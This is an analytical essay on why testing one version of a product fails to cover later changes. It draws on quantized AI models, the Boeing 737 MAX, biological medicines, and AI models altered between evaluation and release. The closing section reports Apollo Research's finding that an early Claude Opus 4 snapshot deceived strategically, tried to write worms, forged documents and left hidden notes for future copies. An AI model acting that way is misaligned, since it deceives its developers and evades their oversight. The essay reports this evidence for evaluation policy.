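A bridging study could determine whether the old results still apply if it includes the right tests. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared versions of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, at different levels of compression. Its open-ended test used requests for practical advice in eight languages, and a second AI model judged whether the answers endorsed a stereotype.

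| Bits per weight, as measured | 16 (original) | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Refuses harmless requests that sound alarming | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Avoids bias in multiple-choice questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Answers general knowledge questions correctly | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Stereotypes in open-ended answers, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | Not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
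| Stereotypes in open-ended answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | Not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

By the independent judge's count, about a quarter of the most compressed version's open-ended answers contained a stereotype. A bridging study limited to refusals and multiple-choice questions would have found no problem even with that version.

The results show that the usual checks can miss a great deal of bias, but the table does not show that quantization caused the stereotypes. Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the original model, which may have produced them just as often. He would need that comparison to support his statement that quantized models reach users "measurably more biased".

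Ferrara doubts that more compression means more bias. The rate rises at every step when the judge is Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same family as the one under test, but stays roughly flat when the judge is Claude. He calls the increase provisional in the paper, and in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), an article for general readers, he calls it the less certain claim. Across five other model families, the changes between 8-bit and 2-bit versions were too small to distinguish from chance. A second open-ended benchmark does provide some evidence of an increase. With Claude as judge, the rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0% between the 5.2-bit and 2.8-bit versions, and it also rose with Qwen3-8B as judge.

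Ferrara proposes that quantization adds a small random error to a model's preferences, which might explain why some behaviours survive compression better than others. Suppose a model prefers declining a stereotype to endorsing it by a margin *m*, and the error has a standard deviation *σ*. The chance that the error reverses the choice is Φ(−*m*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *σ* doubles with each bit removed. A behaviour with a margin of 3*σ* reverses about 0.1% of the time. After one bit is removed, the same margin is only 1.5 standard deviations, and the chance rises to about 7%. A behaviour that starts at 10*σ* still has a margin of 5 standard deviations and almost never reverses. If training has given refusals a wide margin, as Ferrara supposes, tests of refusals will be poor at detecting damage to other behaviours. He presents this account as consistent with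 his data, and three levels of compression are too few to confirm the formula.

The study also found that a file's label does not reliably identify the build. The "4-bit" version of the Qwen model used 5.2 bits per weight on average, and the "2-bit" version used 2.8, because quantization programs keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Ferrara recommends recording the precision and configuration of the version tested in each evaluation, and retesting quantized versions with open-ended questions.

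### Broken files that are perfect copies

Some quantized files fail almost completely. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from 15 lines of models that can write code, all in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Patodiya gave each file 15 easy programming tasks, then gave the suspicious ones a full set of 164. Seven files, all heavily quantized versions of small models, solved at most six of the 164, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. The seven didn't crash or refuse; one, for example, produced a fluent introduction, the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, but no working code.

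The fault lay in the design of the files, specifically the quantization method, rather than in their production. The first version of the study had blamed a production fault, such as a file damaged during conversion, after comparing the files with versions that another distributor had quantized by a different method. Patodiya then took the original weights of five of the seven models and quantized them again with the method that the library appeared to have used. All five rebuilt models matched the library's exactly.

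For four of the five, the main defect was a missing calibration step. Quantization rounds each weight, and a calibration text shows which weights matter most to the model's output, so the program can round those more carefully. With calibration, three versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from solving none of the 164 tasks to solving between 76 and 113. But the same uncalibrated method had produced working files from a smaller model in the same family, so a registry's operators can't tell from the method alone whether a file will work.

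A hash would have confirmed only that the user had received the file the library meant to distribute, so it would not have revealed the failures. Patodiya's 15 tasks identified all seven failures and took about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card. The library was still serving the five rebuilt files unchanged in October 2026, two months after the first tests.

Patodiya also found a fault like K2's. Two files from a volunteer distributor had no chat template, so Ollama used a generic one. With the model's proper template, the same files solved 98 and 101 of the 164 tasks, up from 16 and 18.

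### What a regulator would have to sample

The weights were copied exactly in all these cases, as the premise about copying predicts. But the premise also implies that every remaining difference comes from a change somebody made, and K2 on vLLM is a counterexample. Even if the missing prompt ending counts as a difference in deployment configuration, the premise covers only changes to a configuration, and the engineer had not changed Moonshot's, which the installation never had. Every host builds its own service around the downloaded weights, much as a factory builds a kettle around a supplier's thermostat, and it can make mistakes in assembly.

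The premise might still hold for models that only their developer serves, because one company then controls every layer. However, faults have also appeared on Anthropic's own servers while Claude's weights were unchanged.

For open-weight models, the advice to omit unit sampling is right for copies of the weights, because checking the hash of a second copy is enough, but wrong for hosts' installations. There are far fewer installations than cars. Bruckner's survey found 53 hosts behind a single reseller, OpenRouter, so an inspector could test every host of a popular model instead of drawing a sample. The inspector would need to repeat the tests, since a host can update its serving software on any day, and include tool calls and long answers as well as short questions.

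Quantized models would still need change control even if hosts were sampled. Every host that downloads a quantized file gets the same altered design, so one good test of that file is more useful than many checks that hosts have copied it correctly. It is unclear who should run that test, because the developer may not know that the file exists.

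## Boeing 737 MAX: a design change after the safety assessment

A year before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX airliner in March 2017, Boeing made a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) much more powerful. The FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about the change. MCAS later played a central role in two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

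### What MCAS did

The MAX derives from an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s, and because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when its nose is high relative to the oncoming air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), pilots in a high-speed test turn felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but the FAA requires a smooth response. To correct this, Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then turned to software.

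MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which earlier 737s also had. The original version of MCAS activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force, the load that a hard turn creates, were both high. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

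Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly at low speeds when close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, notes that the redesign extended MCAS to flight at 1g, the load in straight and level flight.

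### Why one faulty sensor mattered more after the change

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. The sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment. A news analysis cited by the House committee found at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

In the original design, a false sensor reading alone would not have activated MCAS in ordinary flight, because the g-force would have been too low. Extending MCAS to 1g removed that protection.

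The larger movement also made it more important for the pilot to respond quickly. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. The original design would have stopped at its 0.6-degree limit after 2.2 seconds, even if the pilot did nothing, but the new design could continue for more than nine seconds.

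MCAS could also keep activating for as long as the false reading lasted. If the pilot did not correct them, two activations could move the stabilizer by up to 5 degrees, compared with 1.2 degrees under the old limit. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight.

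Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, built for the KC-46 military tanker, had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

### What Boeing assessed and what it submitted

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic" on the FAA's scale. The probability of a hazardous failure must be no more than one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessment reached this figure by multiplying the probability that the system would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions. Boeing put the second probability at one in 1,000, so the system's own probability of failure could be as high as one in 10,000. The panel objected that the one-in-1,000 figure, which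 came from FAA guidance, was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

The rating was also based on the assumption that pilots would recognise a false activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they train for. But a failed angle-of-attack sensor sets off other warnings too, and US accident investigators found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once.

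The US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2020) published a timeline, without recommendations, of what happened to the assessment after the redesign. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, Boeing revised its hazard assessment in 2016 to class a false activation as catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing kept its assumption that the pilot would react within four seconds and did not submit the revision to the FAA. It also withheld a separate analysis, because it considered it an internal document, that rated failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely.

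In November 2012, before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to stop a simulated runaway and found the result catastrophic. The House committee found a warning about such a delay in six versions of an internal document from 2015 to 2018. The wording of the warning hardly changed, although the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer more than quadrupled during that time.

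### Who at the FAA knew

FAA flight-test pilots knew about the redesign because they flew the aircraft with it. The engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about it, and he recommended letting Boeing approve the assessment. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. The FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans in late 2013, and all 91 by March 2017. Courthouse News quotes the Inspector General's finding that the officials responsible for pilot training were also unaware of the redesign.

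One of those officials had agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, believing that the system still had its original design. Boeing's chief technical pilot had emailed the request about three hours after the company's leaders approved the redesign, and had written that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight conditions. The House committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign at the time.

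Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the function by name to the FAA and described it as new. It also said that it had told regulators many times about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the redesigned MCAS in flight tests. Its experts had discussed a faulty sensor causing repeated activations, and had concluded that pilots could handle this with familiar techniques.

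Much of this is consistent with the Inspector General's findings, since the flight-test pilots did know. But they were not the people judging the hazard, and telling them did not correct the documents that the engineers used. Boeing's account is also hard to square with the minutes of a 2013 meeting, at which employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. (The House report is the work of the committee's Democratic staff, and according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republican members called it partisan. The minutes and emails it quotes are Boeing's own.)

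Full disclosure might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing's four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, for which the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no supporting studies. The FAA also let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, while its engineers examined MCAS in detail for the first time. But the panel believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. Boeing and the FAA wrote 88 papers on special issues during the MAX's certification, and none was specifically about MCAS.

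### Aircraft that matched the approved design

As with Volkswagen's diesels, checks on production could not have removed the hazard, because every correctly built MAX had the more powerful MCAS and relied on one sensor at a time. This design allowed a single sensor fault to bring down an aircraft. Each crash began with false readings from a sensor on that particular aircraft. Better inspection and maintenance can make such faults rarer, but they can't stop a bird from hitting a sensor in flight.

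In November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required a design change for the whole fleet as the remedy. New flight-control software now makes MCAS compare both sensors.

Most MAX aircraft differed from what Boeing had intended in one respect. A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have worked on every aircraft, but the software made it depend on an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing identified the fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. The same software mistake affected every aircraft without the option, so this was not production variation in the usual sense.

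### The rules on changes

The FAA already had a procedure for design changes, the Changed Product Rule. It lets a maker certify a new version of an old aircraft by examining the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect. The remaining parts can keep their earlier approval.

The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the previous 737 and adding MCAS did not affect how they worked, even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change". It found that the rule worked for separate changes but handled their cumulative effects poorly. The guidance on when a change is "substantial" enough to require a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count changes in software or in the crew's role.

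Other duties applied to changes made during certification. Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX told the committee that a change to MCAS would have required updates to the certification plans. The panel found that Boeing had not updated these plans and some of the safety documents to cover MCAS's extension to low speeds. However, an unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General likewise concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

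The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the maker of an airliner to give the FAA safety-critical information even when the FAA has delegated the certification work. This includes the functions and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, moves flight controls without a pilot's command. The maker must also report later design changes that would materially alter that information. The Act directed the FAA to re-examine how it approves derivatives of older aircraft, and it required an expert review of delegation. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the experts made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all.

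The duty to report changes fixes much of the weakness in oversight that let the MCAS redesign through, but the manufacturer still decides first whether a change is material.

### Minor changes and their combined effect

Boeing's engineers met in June 2016 after a test pilot reported that MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft at low speed. They agreed to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated. The minutes describe all the changes as "minimal" and record the conclusion that no more flight tests were necessary. At the meeting, the engineers also considered a false sensor reading and judged the effect of MCAS to be small compared with the reactions of other systems.

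Boeing had a reason for each of its decisions about MCAS, but some of those reasons depended on design features that other decisions changed.

| Decision | Boeing's reasoning | What the reasoning missed |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS uses one sensor at a time | A false activation was not dangerous enough to require a second sensor | The redesign made a false activation more powerful |
| MCAS can act at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees | The aircraft handled poorly near a low-speed stall | A faulty sensor could now activate MCAS in ordinary flight |
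| MCAS can activate repeatedly | Repeated false activations were no worse than one | The movements add up if the pilot does not fully correct each one |
| The pilots' manual does not mention MCAS | MCAS operated only far outside normal flight conditions | Pilots might face a false activation in ordinary flight without knowing its cause |

Many small changes can be a problem even when they don't interact. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident, for each of ten successive changes, that it made the product no worse. If the doubts are independent, the assessor's confidence that none of the ten made it worse is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For the system in Littlewood and colleagues' worst-case calculation, the bound on the failure probability would be almost nine times as high after the tenth change as after the first.

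A rule that exempts minor changes to aircraft or AI models from retesting therefore needs to limit how many changes a maker can introduce before a full reassessment. The assessor should compare the current version with the last fully assessed version, because comparing it with the previous version will show only the latest small change.

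## Biological medicines: comparing a product before and after a change

Drug companies routinely have to compare a new version of a product with the one they tested. A biological medicine is a medicine made by living cells. Its maker may change the factory, the equipment or the cells' nutrients many times during development and after approval.

Efalizumab, an antibody once sold as Raptiva for the skin disease psoriasis, shows how a change in manufacturing can alter a biological medicine. Hamster cells built each molecule from the same sequence of 1,330 amino acids, but they also attached sugar chains whose ends varied from one molecule to the next. Chemical reactions also altered the electric charge of some molecules. Each vial therefore held a mixture of slightly different molecules, whose proportions could shift with the conditions in the tank and the method of purification. The maker could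 specify the amino acid sequence, but it controlled the mixture mainly through the manufacturing process.

A change to the manufacturing process is hard to classify as either production variation or design change. The medicine keeps its name, sequence and dose, and the maker usually wants it to stay the same, so any difference is unintended, as in production variation. But the maker changed the process on purpose, and the difference affects every later batch, as in a design change, so comparing new batches with each other will not reveal the difference.

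### The comparability exercise

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan share a guideline on such changes, ICH Q5E, named after the International Council for Harmonisation, through which they agree technical standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published its edition as *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005). The guideline applies when a single maker can test the old and new products side by side. The two can count as comparable without being identical, provided they are highly similar and existing knowledge is good enough to predict that the remaining differences will do no harm.

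The guideline does not prescribe a fixed series of tests, but its logic implies that the manufacturer gathers less expensive evidence first and stops once no serious doubt remains.

| Evidence | What the maker compares | When the maker can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory analysis | Structure, purity and stability | The products are highly similar, the methods could have detected any difference that matters, and experience indicates that the observed differences are harmless |
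| Biological activity | What the medicine does to its target in a laboratory assay | The assay is precise enough, covers every relevant activity, and tracks the effect on patients |
| Drug levels in people | How much medicine reaches the blood, and for how long | The remaining doubt was about exposure, and the levels agree within a margin fixed in advance |
| Clinical trials | Benefit, side effects and immune reactions | The trials settle what the other evidence left open |

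Under the guideline, studies in people are chosen case by case, so the last two stopping rules follow from its general logic rather than its wording.

The laboratory work has to go well beyond the tests that a factory runs on every batch before release, because those tests confirm routine quality and cover only some of the medicine's properties. The guideline advises measuring the same property by methods that rest on different physical principles, since one method may detect a difference that another misses. Storage tests can also reveal a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme that is too small for the analysis to find, because the enzyme slowly degrades the medicine on the shelf.

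If the products look alike after this work but the methods are too crude to detect differences that matter, the maker can try better methods or move on to animal or human studies. If the methods have found a difference and the maker can't rule out harm, more laboratory data will probably not help, and the guideline suggests going straight to animal or human studies.

### Efalizumab: higher drug levels after a move between companies

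The biotechnology company XOMA made the efalizumab for the early trials. During the final phase of testing, production moved to its partner, Genentech, which grew the cells on a larger scale and changed the purification and the formulation.

The laboratory evidence was mixed. EMA's *Scientific Discussion* (2004) reports that the two companies' products had comparable biological activity but differed in their sugars and electric charge, and concludes that they were not physicochemically comparable. Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Raptiva* (2007), however, accepts that the laboratory data demonstrated "biocomparability". The two products also reached similar levels in rabbits. This was weak evidence that they would do so in people, because efalizumab doesn't bind to its target in rabbits, and in people the target helps to clear the drug from the blood.

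The FDA asked for a comparison of drug levels in people. The trade publication BioWorld reported that the study, in 99 people, did not meet the preset statistical definition of comparability, and that Genentech's material gave slightly higher blood levels. The companies announced the result on 5 April 2002, according to the Pink Sheet's *Genentech/Xoma Xanelim BLA delay*, and XOMA's shares fell 42% that day.

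The higher levels may not have mattered to patients. Efalizumab works by occupying a receptor on immune cells, and the standard dose already occupied nearly all of these receptors. In *Raptiva (Efalizumab)* (2003), a briefing for the FDA's advisers, Genentech reported no clinically meaningful relationship between drug level and either benefit or safety at the doses it had tested. The EMA also thought the difference in levels probably did not affect the drug's action.

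A trial that happened to use both products raised a different concern. The table gives the percentage of patients whose psoriasis score improved by at least 75% after 12 weeks.

| Weekly dose | XOMA's product | Genentech's product |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 6.7% of 90 patients | 0% of 32 |
| 1 mg per kg of body weight | 26.1% of 180 | 9.6% of 52 |
| 2 mg per kg | 30.8% of 182 | 21.3% of 61 |

Fewer patients responded to the product that had given the higher blood levels. Judging by drug levels alone, one would have expected at least as good a response. However, the Genentech groups were small and their placebo patients also did worse, so chance or differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

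A trial of about 500 patients was already enrolling when the comparison of drug levels failed. Regulators in Europe and Canada relied mainly on trials of Genentech's product and treated the XOMA trials as supporting evidence. In three large trials, 1,348 patients received Genentech's product at the standard dose, and between 24% and 31% responded, against 3% to 4% on placebo. The 9.6% response rate was therefore probably unusually low. However, XOMA's product had a 39% response rate in a separate trial, and the EMA concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the two products were clinically comparable. The data were sufficient to approve Genentech's product on its own trial results, which made comparability much less important.

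Production checks would not have resolved the doubt about whether trials of XOMA's product applied to Genentech's. The EMA found Genentech's process consistent, and all batches of the finished product met their specifications.

### Alglucosidase alfa: one enzyme, two products

Alglucosidase alfa replaces an enzyme that people with Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder, have too little of. Its maker, Genzyme, first produced it in a 160-litre tank and later in a 2,000-litre one. BioCentury's *A liter dissimilar* (2008) reports that in April 2006 the FDA approved the 160-litre version, under the name Myozyme, while the European agency approved only the 2,000-litre version.

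When Genzyme asked to sell the large-tank version in the United States as well, the FDA compared the biochemical characteristics of the two versions and classed them as different products, as Genzyme (2008) told patients. The company said it believed both were safe and effective. The Pink Sheet's *FDA calls one Myozyme different from another* reports that the regulators based their decision on the structure of the carbohydrates (the attached sugars), and that Genzyme had to prepare a new application. A consultant quoted in Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* said the decision gave an idea of how much work a company faces just to move its own product to another site.

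The ruling affected which version patients could get. According to *Myozyme 2000 L Supply Update* (2009), from the patients' association AMDA, American patients under 18 were still receiving the small-tank product in January 2009, while others received the large-tank product through a temporary access programme. In Europe, the large-tank product was approved for patients of all ages.

The FDA later approved a version made in a 4,000-litre tank under a separate name, Lumizyme. Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease* notes that no controlled trial had tested Lumizyme in patients with the infantile form of the disease, or in patients under eight with the late-onset form. The small tank's limited output therefore went to infants and children.

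Genzyme set up a trial to compare the 160-litre and 4,000-litre products in children with the infantile form. The EU Clinical Trials Register lists its main aim as showing that the 4,000-litre product was not inferior to the 160-litre one, judged by changes in the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber. Veeva's *A Noninferiority Study of Alglucosidase Alfa* records that children in the United States received the 160-litre product and children elsewhere the 4,000-litre one. Any difference in medical care between countries could therefore have looked like a difference between the products. The trial ended with four patients enrolled.

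In August 2014 the FDA nevertheless extended Lumizyme's approval to all patients with Pompe disease. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, the agency had concluded from biochemical and clinical data that the 160-litre and 4,000-litre products were comparable. This did not reverse the 2008 ruling, which concerned the 2,000-litre product, but the 4,000-litre version had also been sold as a separate product before the FDA accepted it as comparable. Whether a regulator treats two versions as the same product depends partly on how much evidence it has.

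### What a bridging study presupposes

A company can extrapolate existing results from the old product to the new one only if it can measure attributes that predict the effect on patients. It must also decide in advance how far those attributes may differ, because otherwise it could choose a margin just wide enough for the new product to pass.

*A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturing change to a Chinese copy of omalizumab, an antibody against asthma and hives that the original maker sells as Xolair. The Chinese manufacturer changed the nutrients for the cells that produce the antibody and one purification step, which raised the yield fivefold. It then compared nine batches from the new process with 28 from the old one and 14 batches of Xolair.

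The limits were based on ordinary variation between batches. For attributes with a known high impact on patients, such as biological activity, the new values had to fall within 1.5 standard deviations of the earlier average. For medium-risk attributes, the limit was three standard deviations. The tighter limit is strict enough that about 13% of batches from an unchanged process would fall outside it, if the values follow a normal distribution. A drawback of such limits is that a factory whose batches vary widely has a larger standard deviation and so is allowed larger changes.

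In the human study, 114 healthy men received one injection of either the new product or Xolair. The result is expressed as the ratio of average drug exposure with the new product to average exposure with Xolair. The study passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for this ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25. These limits are reciprocals, so the test is the same if the ratio is inverted. If the true ratio lies outside the limits, the chance of passing is at most about 5%.

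Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 0.998, with an interval from 0.915 to 1.089, so the new product passed. With only 13 men, the same ratio would probably have failed, because the interval would have been about three times as wide on a logarithmic scale, from roughly 0.77 to 1.30. The main advantage of an equivalence test over the usual test for a significant difference is that a study that is too small fails. A small study that looks for a difference tends to find none, and a careless reader may take that as proof that the products match.

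The choice of Xolair for comparison was a precaution against "biological drift", in which a series of small changes takes a medicine away from the one in the original trials. Under ICH Q5E, makers should also consider the combined effect of successive changes, a problem that the aircraft rules handled poorly. Because the human study used Xolair instead of the manufacturer's own earlier version, it does not directly compare drug levels before and after the change. The manufacturer also ran the study itself, and the participants were healthy men, who may respond differently from patients.

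The same kind of difference can be harmless in one medicine and a serious concern in another, so a margin is useful only if we know how the medicine works and which attributes matter. The new omalizumab had slightly more of one sugar structure than Xolair. Wang and colleagues dismissed the difference because omalizumab works by binding another antibody in the blood, and the part of the molecule that carries the sugars plays no role in that binding. But a difference in sugars was enough for the FDA to class Myozyme as two products.

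### Does late training resemble a change of process?

AI developers sometimes keep training a model after evaluators have tested a snapshot of it. Like a new manufacturing process for a medicine, this further training is a deliberate change that affects every copy and may have unintended effects.

Under ICH Q5E, a change made before the first animal studies raises no question of comparability, because all the later tests will use the new product. If the change comes late in development and the company plans no more clinical trials, the comparison must be as thorough as for a medicine already on the market. This rule would transfer easily to model training. Training after the safety tests would need a thorough bridging study unless the developer repeated the tests, but training before them would not need one.

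The resemblance is weaker in one respect, because a drug company usually changes its process hoping to leave the medicine unchanged, while a developer usually trains a model further to change its behaviour. Under the guideline, if a medicine improves in a way that suggests a significant gain in safety or benefit, the two versions may no longer be comparable, and the company should consult the regulator even though the result may be acceptable. Much late training would fall under this exception, with the added difficulty that a model can improve at one task and get worse at another.

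A developer can meet some of the conditions for a bridging study more easily than a drug company. The old snapshot doesn't degrade in storage, so the developer can always compare it directly with the new one. The developer can also set a margin in advance and run a numerical equivalence test on the two snapshots, but it can't base the margin on variation between batches, because copies of a snapshot are identical.

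AI evaluators usually do not know whether the attribute they measure predicts the outcome that matters. In Ferrara's study of compressed models, refusals barely changed even when general knowledge declined, so an evaluator who compared only refusals would have judged the versions equivalent. Drug levels of efalizumab were also a poor guide to outcomes, but pharmacologists could explain that this was because the receptors were already full. For most AI benchmarks, nobody has a comparable explanation of why a score should predict what a model will do for its users.

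Under ICH Q5E, a company in that position has to consider testing the effect itself as well as doing laboratory analysis. The nearest equivalent for a developer is repeating the original safety tests on the final snapshot, which is often far cheaper than a clinical trial. The developer then no longer has to extrapolate from the old snapshot to the new one, but still has to extrapolate from the tests to actual use.

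## AI models changed between testing and release

Three AI models released in spring 2025 each differed from the version that produced a widely reported result. The differences were in the design, so inspecting more copies of the weights would not have revealed them.

### o3: one name for two models

In December 2024 OpenAI presented a reasoning model called o3. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and were then hard for AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested the model on unpublished puzzles. OpenAI released o3 four months later, and the foundation tested the released version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares the results and calls the December version o3-preview.

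| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Low compute | 76% |
| o3-preview | High compute | 88% |
| Released o3 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | High reasoning effort | Not scored |

The labels "low" and "high" mean different things for the two models. For o3-preview, they describe how much computation ARC Prize allowed. The low run qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, and the limits were lifted for the high run. When ARC Prize announced the scores in December, it said the high run used 172 times as much computation as the low run. For the released o3, the labels are settings for reasoning effort. OpenAI indicated that the product does not offer the amount of computation that the preview had. The scores of 76% and 41% are both labelled "low", but no two rows of the table compare the models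 at equal computation.

The high setting of the released o3 might have come closest to the preview, but the model often timed out or failed to respond. It answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 could be anywhere from about 30%, if it had failed the rest, to about 93%, if it had solved them. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because too few answers came back. The 82% probably overstates the model's accuracy, since the answers that came back first were more often right.

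The two models differed in more than computation. OpenAI said it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released o3 on it directly. The released o3 was also a different model, which accepted images and had been tuned for chat and other products. Because several things changed at once, the scores can't show how much each one mattered. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 76% and 53%, which is about three and a half times its standard error. The gap would still be 16 points if the medium run had solved the seven puzzles for which it returned no answer.

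The December scores were of little use to somebody deciding whether to pay for o3, because the version tested never went on sale. They would have been more useful to a safety evaluator, since overestimating what a model can do leads to unnecessary precautions rather than missing ones. The dangerous case is underestimating a model, which can happen when evaluators test it with little computation and customers then run it with more.

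### Llama 4 Maverick: a variant for the leaderboard

The website LMArena ranks AI models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1,417, which put the model second. The version tested was one that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released, which its announcement called an "experimental chat version". LMArena then added the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd.

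LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta had disclosed the difference, but in small print, and both versions shared the name readers remembered.

Meta had two variants at the same time, sent one to the leaderboard and published the other, whereas o3-preview was an earlier stage of the product. A rule that only requires retesting after a change would not cover Meta's case, because Meta did not need to change anything after the test. The rule would also have to require that the tested version be the one released.

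Meta was found out quickly because it had published the weights of the released version, so LMArena could test them. Users of that version also complained of uneven quality, which Meta attributed to hosts not yet having it installed properly. Hosts of Kimi K2 had the same problem later that year, so a poor result from an open-weight model can come from either a different design or a faulty installation.

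### Claude Opus 4: advice against an early snapshot

In the third case, which concerns safety more directly, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of its model Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. Apollo Research specialises in tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against its developers' wishes. In a typical test, a model that has a goal reads that its operators plan to replace it with a model that has a different one, and the testers watch what it does.

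Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reproduces Apollo's finding that an early snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although these attempts would probably not have worked. Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

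Anthropic had made similar observations, which it believed arose mainly, though not only, because the snapshot deferred too readily to harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". In Anthropic's own tests, early snapshots would shop for stolen identities or give advice on terrorist attacks when a system prompt called for it. In a test that asked them to sell sham medical products through an advice app, they almost always complied.

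While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only dataset in that stage of training that included harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but did not think the omission explained everything, and it had to make several other changes to its training methods before the problem largely disappeared. On the test with sham medical products, the final model returned to the low rate of earlier Claude models.

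The missing dataset is hard to classify as either a design change or production variation. It resembles a production-line mistake because nobody decided to leave it out. But if Anthropic had released the early snapshot, every user would have received the same defect, and checking copies against the snapshot would not have revealed it. Checking the training run against its plan would have revealed the defect, as testing the snapshot's behavior did.

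Apollo had not tested the final model when Anthropic published the card. Anthropic wrote that it had no results from the same tests on the final version, but believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits.

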